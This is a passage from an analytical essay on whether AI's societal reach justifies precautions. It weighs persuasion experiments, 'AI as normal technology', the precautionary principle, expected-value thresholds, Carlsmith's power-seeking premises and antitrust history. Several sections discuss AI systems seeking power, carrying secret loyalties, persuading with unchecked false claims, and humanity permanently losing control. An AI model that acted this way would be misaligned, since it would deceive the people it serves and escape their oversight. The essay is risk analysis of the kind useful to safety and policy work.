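A company could also become rich enough to gain power over a government without a coup. Technology companies have already used their reach to pressure governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The two sides reached a deal, but the government would have been in a much weaker position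 if one of these companies had been paying most of Australia's taxes.

80,000 Hours lists several good reasons to doubt that power will become so concentrated. Most people who are powerful today would lose by it, so they will resist. Competition may keep the best systems cheap and widely available. Concentration could also reduce some dangers, since a developer without rivals has less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons. These points make an AI-assisted dictatorship less likely than the scenarios suggest, but several of them depend on people noticing in time. Secret loyalties in AI systems would be dangerous because the generals and ministers with the most to lose wouldn't know about them.

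### Persuasion without canvassers

Persuading the public has also always needed many willing people. A party that wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters would need about 11.7 million hours of work, or some 6,700 full-time canvassers for a year. Many of those canvassers would refuse to argue for something they found repugnant.

Chatbots already reach more people than that. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI can change people's minds. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

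In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

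| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Extra points AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied their old conversations did slightly better, but still did 4.1 points worse than the AI.

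The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was saying false things. So if an AI's owner didn't care about the truth, listeners probably wouldn't notice the false claims.

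In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations was still detectable. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage, though a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before an election or repeat them. The experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Participants were also paid to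 listen to a stranger for a quarter of an hour, and most voters would decline to do that.

A political party gains little from AI if its opponents have equally good AI. The company that supplies both may gain more, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. If most people used the same few chatbots, the company could change the chatbots' politics with a single decision, much as the Nazi government could change the politics of German radio in 1933.

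### A danger inherited from the owner

To apply the general premise to an AI system with its own aims, someone has to show that the system resembles a state or a corporation in the ways that matter. That comparison is unnecessary for an obedient system, because its owner may be a state or a corporation. If an unaccountable government is dangerous by default, it remains dangerous after it buys AI, which also increases what it can do.

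AI could also make an accountable government less accountable by extending the government's reach while removing a reason to listen to the people. Bengal suffered from a similar combination under the East India Company.

AI Impacts records the objection that this sort of argument applies to anything that makes some people more powerful, so it fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous. Gunpowder, railways and the telegraph all strengthened governments. But railways also made governments dependent on railway workers. In October 1905, Russian railway workers began a strike that spread across the empire, and within weeks the Tsar had promised an elected parliament. AI is unusual among inventions that strengthen rulers because it could also replace the workers those rulers depend on.

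The danger an AI tool inherits depends on its owner. A bakery doesn't become a powerful institution by using AI to plan its deliveries. If Denmark's tax office automates its work and the courts can still overrule it, Danes have little new to fear from it. This version of the argument therefore supports precautions aimed at owners, such as keeping human soldiers who can refuse orders, but gives little reason for precautions against a model that a hospital uses to read scans.

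### Electricity and other bundles

Nobody directs the combined effect of a general-purpose technology, so no single owner could be the source of its danger. Electricity is the hardest case for the premise that the power to reshape society makes a technology dangerous by default, because people have lived with it for over a century and nobody treats its producers as a threat to human existence.

In October 1889, New Yorkers watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in a tangle of overhead wires, and the city soon began cutting dangerous wires down. A defender of the premise could cite this as evidence that people weren't relaxed about electricity at first. But New Yorkers acted because they had seen the current kill a man, not because they were worried about electricity's power to change society, which turned out to be enormous.

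Electricity did create a global danger, because burning coal in power stations is a major cause of climate change. Someone in 1882 who distrusted electricity because of its reach would have been right to expect serious harm. But they would have had no reason to prefer waterfalls to coal as a source of power, which is the precaution that would have helped.

The other objection is that "AI" covers many different things, including spam filters, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, chatbots and guided weapons. AI Impacts objects that the large impacts of such a broad category don't show whether it is dangerous. The breadth also makes AI a poor target for precautions, because a rule that makes sense for weapons would be absurd for spam filters.

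This objection is weaker against advanced AI than against AI in general. A kettle and a lift both use electricity, but a fault in the kettle's design doesn't affect the lift. If a hospital, a bank and an army all built their software on the same model, a flaw in that model could affect all three. Whether AI is one technology or many therefore depends partly on how many separate models people use.

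### Speed, control and reversibility

Differences in reach can't explain why people fear some technologies much more than others. Nuclear power stations supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, so nuclear energy affects daily life far less than electricity does, but people have always feared it more. Three other features might explain the difference.

| Technology | How fast did it spread or develop? | Who controls it? | Can people reverse it? |
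|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Presses in over 200 European towns within about 50 years | Many independent printers | Hardly; Francis I of France banned printing in 1535 and soon gave up |
| Electricity | First public power stations in 1882, about a third of American homes by 1920 | Mostly local and regional suppliers | They can close a power station, but not easily live without the supply |
| Nuclear energy | Under seven years from the discovery of fission to the bomb | A small number of governments and licensed operators | South Africa dismantled its bombs, but nobody can undo an explosion |
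| AI chatbots | About 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT in under three years | A few leading companies, with rivals close behind | A company can withdraw its model, but not copies that others have downloaded |

Printing was hard to reverse and helped to cause a century of religious conflict, but no single person controlled it. 80,000 Hours says it helped to shift power from the church to city merchants, so the two groups would probably have disagreed about how dangerous it was. Electricity spread slowly enough for people to learn from accidents. Nuclear weapons came quickly, a few leaders controlled them, and one mistake could have killed millions. In this small sample, a technology's speed, how few people control it and how hard it is to reverse predict danger better than how much it reshapes society.

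But speed, concentrated control, irreversibility and reach don't show that a technology will do harm. Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, a few firms controlled them, billions of people received them, and an injection can't be undone. The vaccines saved millions of lives. The first three features did make it important to test the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers first, since an undetected fault could have injured a great many people before anyone stopped it. Those features make a mistake harder to correct, and reach increases the number of people it affects, but how likely a mistake is has to be judged separately.

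Advanced AI could well change society quickly. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk that he expects a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in much less time. As the title suggests, he still doesn't expect the worst.

Control over AI is harder to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could partly contain nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium. AI, they argue, has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the best systems within months. If they are right, AI is more like printing, and the greater danger is that anyone can misuse it. 80,000 Hours fears that a company whose AI improves itself could pull far ahead of everyone else. We can't simply add these two dangers together, because a capability that everybody has can't give one company a monopoly.

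People may also find AI hard to give up, even though a program is easy to switch off. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines are good enough. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If they had listened, they would have faced a serious shortage a few years later, because radiologists' work turned out to be much harder to automate than he expected.

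### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for treating AI like electricity. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. They think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

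"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that change will be slow because companies need years to reorganise their work around a new tool. For example, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People use it much more now, so these figures are out of date, but they still illustrate the difference between trying a technology and depending on it.

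Their more important argument for the AI premise is that intelligence isn't power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and an AI system has only as much power as people give it. An accounting program that can read invoices but can't send money can't steal any, however intelligent it is. So they recommend limiting what systems can do, monitoring them, and giving them important tasks only after they have proved reliable at minor ones. Narayanan discussed AI in an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

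*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, clarified the scope of the argument. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new hacking tool the day they get it. Against misuse, the paper recommends that governments strengthen defences throughout society instead of trying to keep dangerous systems out of everyone's hands. It sets a higher bar for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, that burden people who aren't responsible for them, or that bypass ordinary lawmaking. It doesn't rule such measures out, but it rejects the idea that a technology's great power is enough to justify them.

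*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that adoption may be slow but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption reflects how companies and ministries work, and that a change can take decades and still be unprecedented. It also says that AI does the thinking that earlier technologies only helped people do. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* similarly says that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they will turn to next.

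The reply's best evidence comes from chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which people and computers played as a team, and for years such teams beat the strongest computers. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and expect most fields to differ. As evidence against their view, the reply cites protein structures, which computers now predict far better than people could.

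But chess also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The best chess program in the world can beat anyone, yet it has no power, because nobody has put it in charge of anything. The example does show that a person who supervises a better player will improve the result by interfering less. In business, that can make supervision expensive. If one bank lets its AI approve loans immediately and another makes a manager check each one, the second may lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues think competition like this will lead companies and states to hand over more and more decisions to AI, even if each would prefer to keep them.

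People can resist this pressure if a rule binds all the competitors. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s, but airlines still employ two pilots because regulators require it, and no airline loses business by complying. No regulator can impose such a rule on rival armies, so a general who wants a person to approve every strike may face an enemy that strikes faster without that step.

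## How much risk-specific argument is still needed

Regulators require two pilots on airline flights because pilots sometimes fall ill or make mistakes. The burden premise doesn't require such a specific reason. It holds that people should take precautions against whatever is dangerous by default, even before anyone shows how the harm would come about. How reasonable this is depends partly on what "by default" means, but mostly on how demanding the precaution is. Someone who wants a company to report its accidents needs a much weaker argument than someone who wants to close it down.

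### The case for a low bar

The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price defends this rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which he wrote after the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Courts let some guilty people go because punishing innocent people is so bad. Price thinks wrongly dismissing existential risk would be worse than wrongly worrying about it, so people who dismiss the risk have to meet a much higher standard of proof.

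Price compares AI with commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that threatens the species. Nobody could show that advanced AI meets this standard. Airlines know their accident rate because they fly tens of millions of times a year, but nobody can develop advanced AI that many times to see how often it goes wrong. Requiring such proof before development could proceed would forbid any new technology that might conceivably end the world. But Price is writing about which risks deserve attention, and he recommends only that researchers and institutions study short-term and long-term risks together.

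His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued for hours against launching in freezing weather because the cold could make the rubber seals in the boosters fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said its goal was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers interviewed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

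The managers should have listened to Boisjoly, as Price says. But Boisjoly knew which part might fail and in what weather, so he could ask NASA to wait for a warmer day. Similarly, engineers who know that reactors overheat can install cooling pumps.

Some people who worry about AI go further than Price and claim that capability alone puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a system safe. In one of their thought experiments, a book contains accurate instructions for killing everybody. Even if only one person in a hundred were wicked or foolish enough to use it, it would be sensible to burn the book before anyone picked it up, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. They claim that a system able to work out the same instructions would deserve the same treatment, whatever its goals.

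The thought experiment is persuasive because it assumes a way for the harm to happen: such instructions exist, they work, and nobody can stop the person or machine that follows them. Critics of the arguments about AI dispute all three assumptions. The book also has no other use, so nothing is lost by burning it, whereas a system clever enough to write it might also work out how to cure cancer.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes less about mechanisms. Its first premise is that AI will probably change every aspect of life, and do so faster than anything has since our species began. Its second is that such rapid change is hard to steer, especially when the technology is new and powerful countries, companies and AI systems have different goals. It concludes that the result could be very bad for people, without saying how likely that is.

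The first premise is a very strong prediction, and someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity will reject it. But the conclusion is so weak that a much smaller change would support it. The argument is most useful for working out what to recommend without guessing where the danger lies. The essay recommends governments and AI companies that can respond sensibly to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace, and the rule of law. These would be good even if AI turned out to be harmless. The essay also suggests, very tentatively, that people may need many AI systems wiser than themselves to get through the transition. Someone who feared power-seeking AI might want the opposite, and we can't use the argument to choose between these views.

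### From power to harm

Other writers want an account of how power would lead to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide a typical path to catastrophe into stages. Something goes wrong with an AI system or its use, the failure has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, and people fail to stop them. For the catastrophe to be existential, the survivors must also be unable to recover. Evidence for one stage doesn't establish the next. If a model breaks into a computer network, for example, we still know little about whether a country could restore its electricity afterwards.

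They treat concentrated power the same way. If a few companies or officials control the most capable AI, that alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Someone still has to explain how their influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss once one has happened, the probability of an existential outcome through a catastrophe is *p*(1 − *Q*). For example, if *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the existential risk is 0.5%. Raising *Q* to 97.5% would halve that risk without making the catastrophe less likely. Grain stores and spare transformers could therefore reduce existential risk even if nobody knew what would cause the disaster. The formula leaves out a gradual loss of human control without a catastrophe, which Sienicki and Sienicki count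 separately.

Their full standard is too demanding for the burden premise. A precaution can be worthwhile even if people would recover from the disaster it prevents, so its supporters need not explain why recovery would fail. But the two questions about power are reasonable, and people can answer them without predicting events in detail. In 1765, a critic of the East India Company could have pointed out that its employees were greedy and that nobody could expel them, without foreseeing the drought of 1769. This would still have been a risk-specific argument, and it would have suggested a remedy, which was to give somebody the power to dismiss and punish the employees.

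A similar argument about power-seeking AI leaves more questions to answer. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask why AI systems would seek power, why they would succeed, why their success would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. They mention several ways the systems might succeed. The systems might be far more capable than people, an enormous number of copies might work together, or people might hand over control because the systems are useful. If one of these explanations fails, another may still hold. Bales and colleagues advise readers to expect plausibility rather than proof from such arguments, which seems right for a decision about precautions, since people routinely take precautions without proof that harm will occur.

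### Probabilities without a track record

People who want strict precautions often cite an estimate of the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these estimates no weight. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and working out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have neither a set of similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

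Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median estimate among experienced forecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. They would greatly overestimate the risk of one-in-a-million disasters. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably distinguish this forecaster from a perfect one.

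Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify its restrictions to the people who bear them. This is compatible with Price's position, although the two seem to put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Price is concerned with dismissing a risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor with restricting people because of it. An argument can be strong enough that a risk should not be dismissed but too weak to justify restrictions, just as police can investigate someone on suspicion but a court needs proof to send them to prison.

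Their scepticism also creates a problem for their own advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident about this either. They can fairly reply that they have given reasons elsewhere, such as the danger of relying on a few models with the same flaws. But then they too are reasoning from a plausible mechanism without a reliable probability, and people who fear AI can do the same.

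*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to show how much of an estimate is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be certain of only one star, so your evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3.

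Two experts who both put the risk from AI at 25% may mean different things. One may have a lot of evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against, while the other may have almost none. In Lohn's example, the second expert has a Belief in catastrophe of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997.

The argument from institutions leaves us in roughly the second expert's position: a catastrophe is plausible, but we have little evidence that one will happen. We can't decide what to do from Belief and Plausibility in that position, because almost any level of risk that would justify action lies between 0.001 and 0.997. But we can see from them that the second expert has much more to gain from research, which is like looking at the hidden sides of the die.

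### Precautions carry risks too

The burden premise is a version of the precautionary principle, which governments have used since the 1970s, mostly to protect health and the environment. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak form of the principle, because it assumes that somebody has identified a threat and a measure worth its cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof. The burden premise resembles the strong form in reversing the burden of proof, but it applies only to things with great power.

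Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option. For example, if a government delays an AI system that detects cancer, some patients may die whom the system would have saved, but if it approves the system, a hidden fault may kill others.

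In the 1990s, the United States government restricted the export of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages from the police. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention, the government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such a program. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The government was right that criminals would use encryption, but it underestimated how much everyone else would need it. Even a sound argument about a specific risk can therefore support a bad precaution.

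The objection is even stronger when the possible loss is enormous and the only evidence is that the loss is possible. Pascal argued that people should bet on God because the reward might be infinite. Critics replied that there might be another god who punishes people for making that bet. Similarly, advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but banning it might leave us without the only tool that could stop an engineered plague. If we had to take a precaution whenever extinction was merely possible, we would have to both ban advanced AI and allow it.

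Sandin, Peterson and colleagues defend the principle in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*. They argue that it is no vaguer than other principles for making decisions, and that people can make it precise as they apply it. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, concludes that none of the three charges, vagueness, incoherence and harmful effects, is a reason to abandon it altogether. A post in LSE's *Risky Business* recommends limiting it to systemic, global dangers. A regulator could then decide on ordinary grounds whether to delay or approve the cancer detector, because the principle would not forbid both.

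That limit helps with cancer detectors but not with the plague, since a plague would also be global. To choose between keeping the ban and repealing it, we have to ask which catastrophe is more likely and whether the ban would prevent it. A defender of the principle can require some evidence of danger beyond possibility, which rules out most imaginary threats. This makes the principle much more sensible, but great power alone is then no longer enough to trigger it.

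A defender might instead say that avoiding catastrophe always takes priority over ordinary benefits, but people often accept tiny catastrophic risks for such benefits. International flights can spread a new virus around the world, and few people would give up all foreign holidays to prevent it. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any such trade-off. Some people may conclude that we should stop making these trade-offs, but anyone who wants to keep making them needs a rule that weighs the risks against the benefits.

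Another reason to favour precaution is that extinction is permanent, whereas a government can lift a ban. This is a good reason to accept some delay while people learn more. It is a weaker reason for a delay with no end date, because the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment are also permanent.

### When a precaution pays

A simple calculation can show how these considerations fit together. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates for AI. Suppose there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*. A precaution costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the risk, so that *e* = 0.5 means it halves the probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *c* and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution therefore pays if *peL* is greater than *c*, or

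*p* > *c* ÷ (*eL*).

If *c* is 1 and *L* is 100, the precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 2% for an *e* of 0.5, or above 10% for an *e* of 0.1. The table shows the threshold for larger losses, with *c* still 1.

| Loss (*L*) | Removes half the risk | Removes a tenth of the risk | Removes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 10% | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | Never pays |
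| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | Never pays |

The first two columns of percentages support Price. When the possible loss is ten times as large, a precaution is justified at a tenth of the probability. If AI has great reach, *L* is large, so the argument from institutions does lower the probability needed to justify a precaution. But no loss is large enough to justify a precaution that doesn't work, as the last column shows.

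A precaution may also make things worse. Then *e* is negative, and a larger *L* counts against the precaution. People who fear that a single company will dominate AI may want developers to let anyone download their models, while people who fear that terrorists will use AI to make weapons may want to forbid this. In the original "AI as Normal Technology" essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases for now but admit that they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. If we think a policy is equally likely to reduce the risk by a tenth or increase it by a tenth, then on average it would not change the risk, and pointing out that AI is extremely powerful would make the choice more worrying without helping us decide.

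A risk-specific argument is therefore useful because it can raise or lower *p* and show which precautions have a high *e*. Arguments about power do little to identify those precautions, even when they are right about the danger.

The calculation also explains why research is easier to justify than most other measures. Suppose *p* is 5%, *L* is 100, and two precautions each cost 1. One would halve the risk and the other would do nothing, but nobody knows which is which. The best choice is to adopt both, which costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If research could identify the one that works, people could adopt only that one and gain 1.5. The research would therefore be worth paying up to 1 for, which is as much as either precaution costs.

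We can't do this calculation for AI with any confidence, because people disagree about every number in it. But a government that decides whether to allow a risky activity is implicitly judging whether the risk is below the threshold, even if it never writes down a number.

### What Carlsmith's premises supply

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from a general picture similar to the one behind the argument from institutions. Intelligent agents have transformed the world, so building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". People often support this by saying that chimpanzees would have been unwise to create humans. He finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but don't control what happens to mice, and people will have much more influence over how AI develops than chimpanzees had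 over human evolution. He thinks the general picture makes it reasonable to expect dramatic effects and to wonder whether people could control them.

He then argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column adds examples of measures that might make each premise less likely to be true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Measure that might reduce it |
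|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | Limits on the largest training runs |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Narrower tools that do the same work |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Research on alignment |
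| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Tests before release and limits on access |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Reliable ways to detect and shut down such systems |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, since this is a judgment about value |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He wrote the original report before ChatGPT existed, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

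The premises are more useful than the total because they show where a measure would act. If better tests halved the fourth probability, from 65% to 32.5%, the total would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. The tests would have an *e* of 0.5 and, with the earlier values of *c* and *L*, would be worth adopting at any risk above 2%. Poor tests that reduced the fourth probability by only a tenth would be worth adopting only at a risk above 10%, which Carlsmith's second estimate exceeds but his first does not. No government should let its policy depend on a number that can double in about a year. But the better tests would be worth adopting on both estimates, so improving the tests matters more here than settling the probability.

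This use of the premises assumes that changing one probability doesn't change the others. But better tests might make companies more willing to deploy risky systems, as drivers with good brakes may drive faster. The premises also cover only one route to catastrophe. They leave out a dictator with an obedient AI, and tests for unintended power-seeking wouldn't help with a system that seeks power because its owner told it to.

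Long lists of premises can mislead in both directions. Each extra step lowers the overall probability, so someone can make almost any disaster look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A vivid story can make a disaster look more likely than it is, because each step seems natural once we have accepted the one before. Still, a critic can dispute one of Carlsmith's numbers and see how much the overall probability changes, which is impossible with the bare claim that AI is powerful.

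### From research to bans

How much a general argument can justify depends on how burdensome the measure is, whom it restricts, and whether it would work against many different dangers. The table gives a rough grading.

| Measure | How far the argument from power supports it | What its supporters still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Research, monitoring and reporting of accidents | Strongly | Little, beyond a reasonable cost |
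| Emergency planning, backups and better computer security | Fairly strongly | That the defences would help in several kinds of disaster |
| Ways to stop, correct or withdraw a system | Fairly strongly, if people would otherwise lose control of it | That the controls would work, and who should hold them |
| Tests that a system must pass before release | Partly | What the tests should look for and what counts as failure |
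| Limits on who may build or use certain systems | Weakly | Which harm the limits would prevent, and why milder measures would not |
| A long pause or a ban | Hardly at all | A substantial risk, and good reason to think that a ban would reduce it |

Research and monitoring come first because they are cheap, restrict few people, and help us choose other measures. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also support them, calling for more money for research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, and early warning systems. They expect all of these to help however AI develops. People could support these measures whether they consider extinction likely or absurd.

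Keeping the ability to stop a system also deserves a high grade, because almost every path to disaster, including those nobody has imagined, requires people to fail to correct something in time. A landlord can install fire exits without knowing whether a fire will start in the kitchen or the wiring. The narrower worry, about power that people can't correct, is more useful here than the general premise because we can see from it what to protect. We would still face hard choices. A switch that lets one official turn off a country's AI systems gives that official a great deal of power, and a system that runs hospitals may be dangerous to switch off.

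Tests before release require more specific knowledge, because testers have to know what to look for. A laboratory can check whether a model helps beginners make a dangerous virus only because somebody has suggested that it might. Engineers could also test more generally, by checking whether a system follows its instructions in unfamiliar situations. But someone must decide how many failures are too many, and that depends on what the system will control. One mistake in a thousand might be acceptable in a program that recommends films but not in one that controls a dam.

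Restrictions on particular people or companies need an even stronger argument, because those who lose out may have done nothing wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention asks supporters to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would also forbid downloadable models or prevent AI researchers from moving abroad. If rivals can match the best models within months, as the essay claims, restrictions on access may only provide a few months' delay, and supporters need to explain how people would use that time. The delay could be very valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their software, but much less so if nobody had a plan.

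A ban has the largest downside, so it depends most on specific evidence. Suppose the downside were 20 on the scale of the earlier example, where the loss from disaster was 100, and the ban removed 90% of the risk. It would be justified if the probability of disaster were above about 22%. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be about 2.2%, which is why people who count the loss of all future generations often find a ban easy to justify. But if other countries ignored the ban and carried on almost as fast, it might remove only 1% of the risk. Even with a loss of 1,000, it would then do more harm than good, however likely the disaster was.

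## Where law acts on size and reach before harm is shown

Long before anyone proposed a ban on advanced AI, lawmakers and judges were deciding how much evidence they needed to restrict powerful companies. They have often treated a company's power as a reason to watch it, and sometimes as a reason to hold it to stricter rules, but seldom as an offence.

### Whether a monopoly is an offence in America

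The Sherman Act of 1890 made it unlawful to "monopolize" any part of American trade. The Act doesn't define the word, so courts had to decide whether a company breaks the law by being a monopoly or only by what it does to become or remain one.

In 1911 the government sued to break up the United States Steel Corporation, which financiers had formed ten years earlier by combining competing steelmakers. The government argued that the combination's power made it unlawful "regardless of purpose". The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920) took this to mean that any strong producer is a menace because "there is potency in it for mischief". The majority dismissed this idea, which is close to the general premise, as an obvious fallacy. It held that the law "does not make mere size an offence" and that courts should punish acts. The company had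 at times fixed prices with its rivals, but it had stopped before the government sued. Three of the seven justices who took part dissented.

The majority was impressed that no competitor said the company had forced prices on it, and that none of the 200 customers who testified complained. This is weaker evidence than it seems. When the biggest producer charges a high price, smaller producers can charge it too and make more money, so they have no reason to object. The company also chose the 200 customers from some 40,000, although the government could have called any of the others and didn't.

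Twenty-five years later, Judge Learned Hand came closer to treating power as the offence. The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of new aluminium, but buyers could also use imports and recycled scrap. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Hand (1945) compared three ways of calculating Alcoa's market share.

| Does scrap count as competition? | Does the metal Alcoa used in its own products count? | Alcoa's share |
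|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | About 33% |
| Yes | Yes | About 64% |
| No | Yes | Over 90% |

Hand was certain that a 33% share was not a monopoly and that 90% was, but he doubted that 64% was. He chose the 90% figure, which excluded scrap, because the scrap came from metal that Alcoa had once made, so Alcoa could allow for it when deciding how much to produce. A rule about size therefore still depends on an argument about what to measure, as AI Impacts found with the impact of AI.

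Hand held that once the government had proved a monopoly, Alcoa had to prove that it had not abused its power. He added that whether it had done so made no difference, because Congress "forbad all" trusts, good or bad. Alcoa's profits were only about 10% a year, but that did not help its case. In Hand's view, a monopolist can't avoid using its power, because it has to sell at some price and it sets that price. This reasoning works for a seller but not for every holder of power, since an army can remain unused. Hand also thought Congress had wanted to end the helplessness of individuals before great concentrations of capital. That reason is closer to Pettit's objection to domination than to any prediction about prices.

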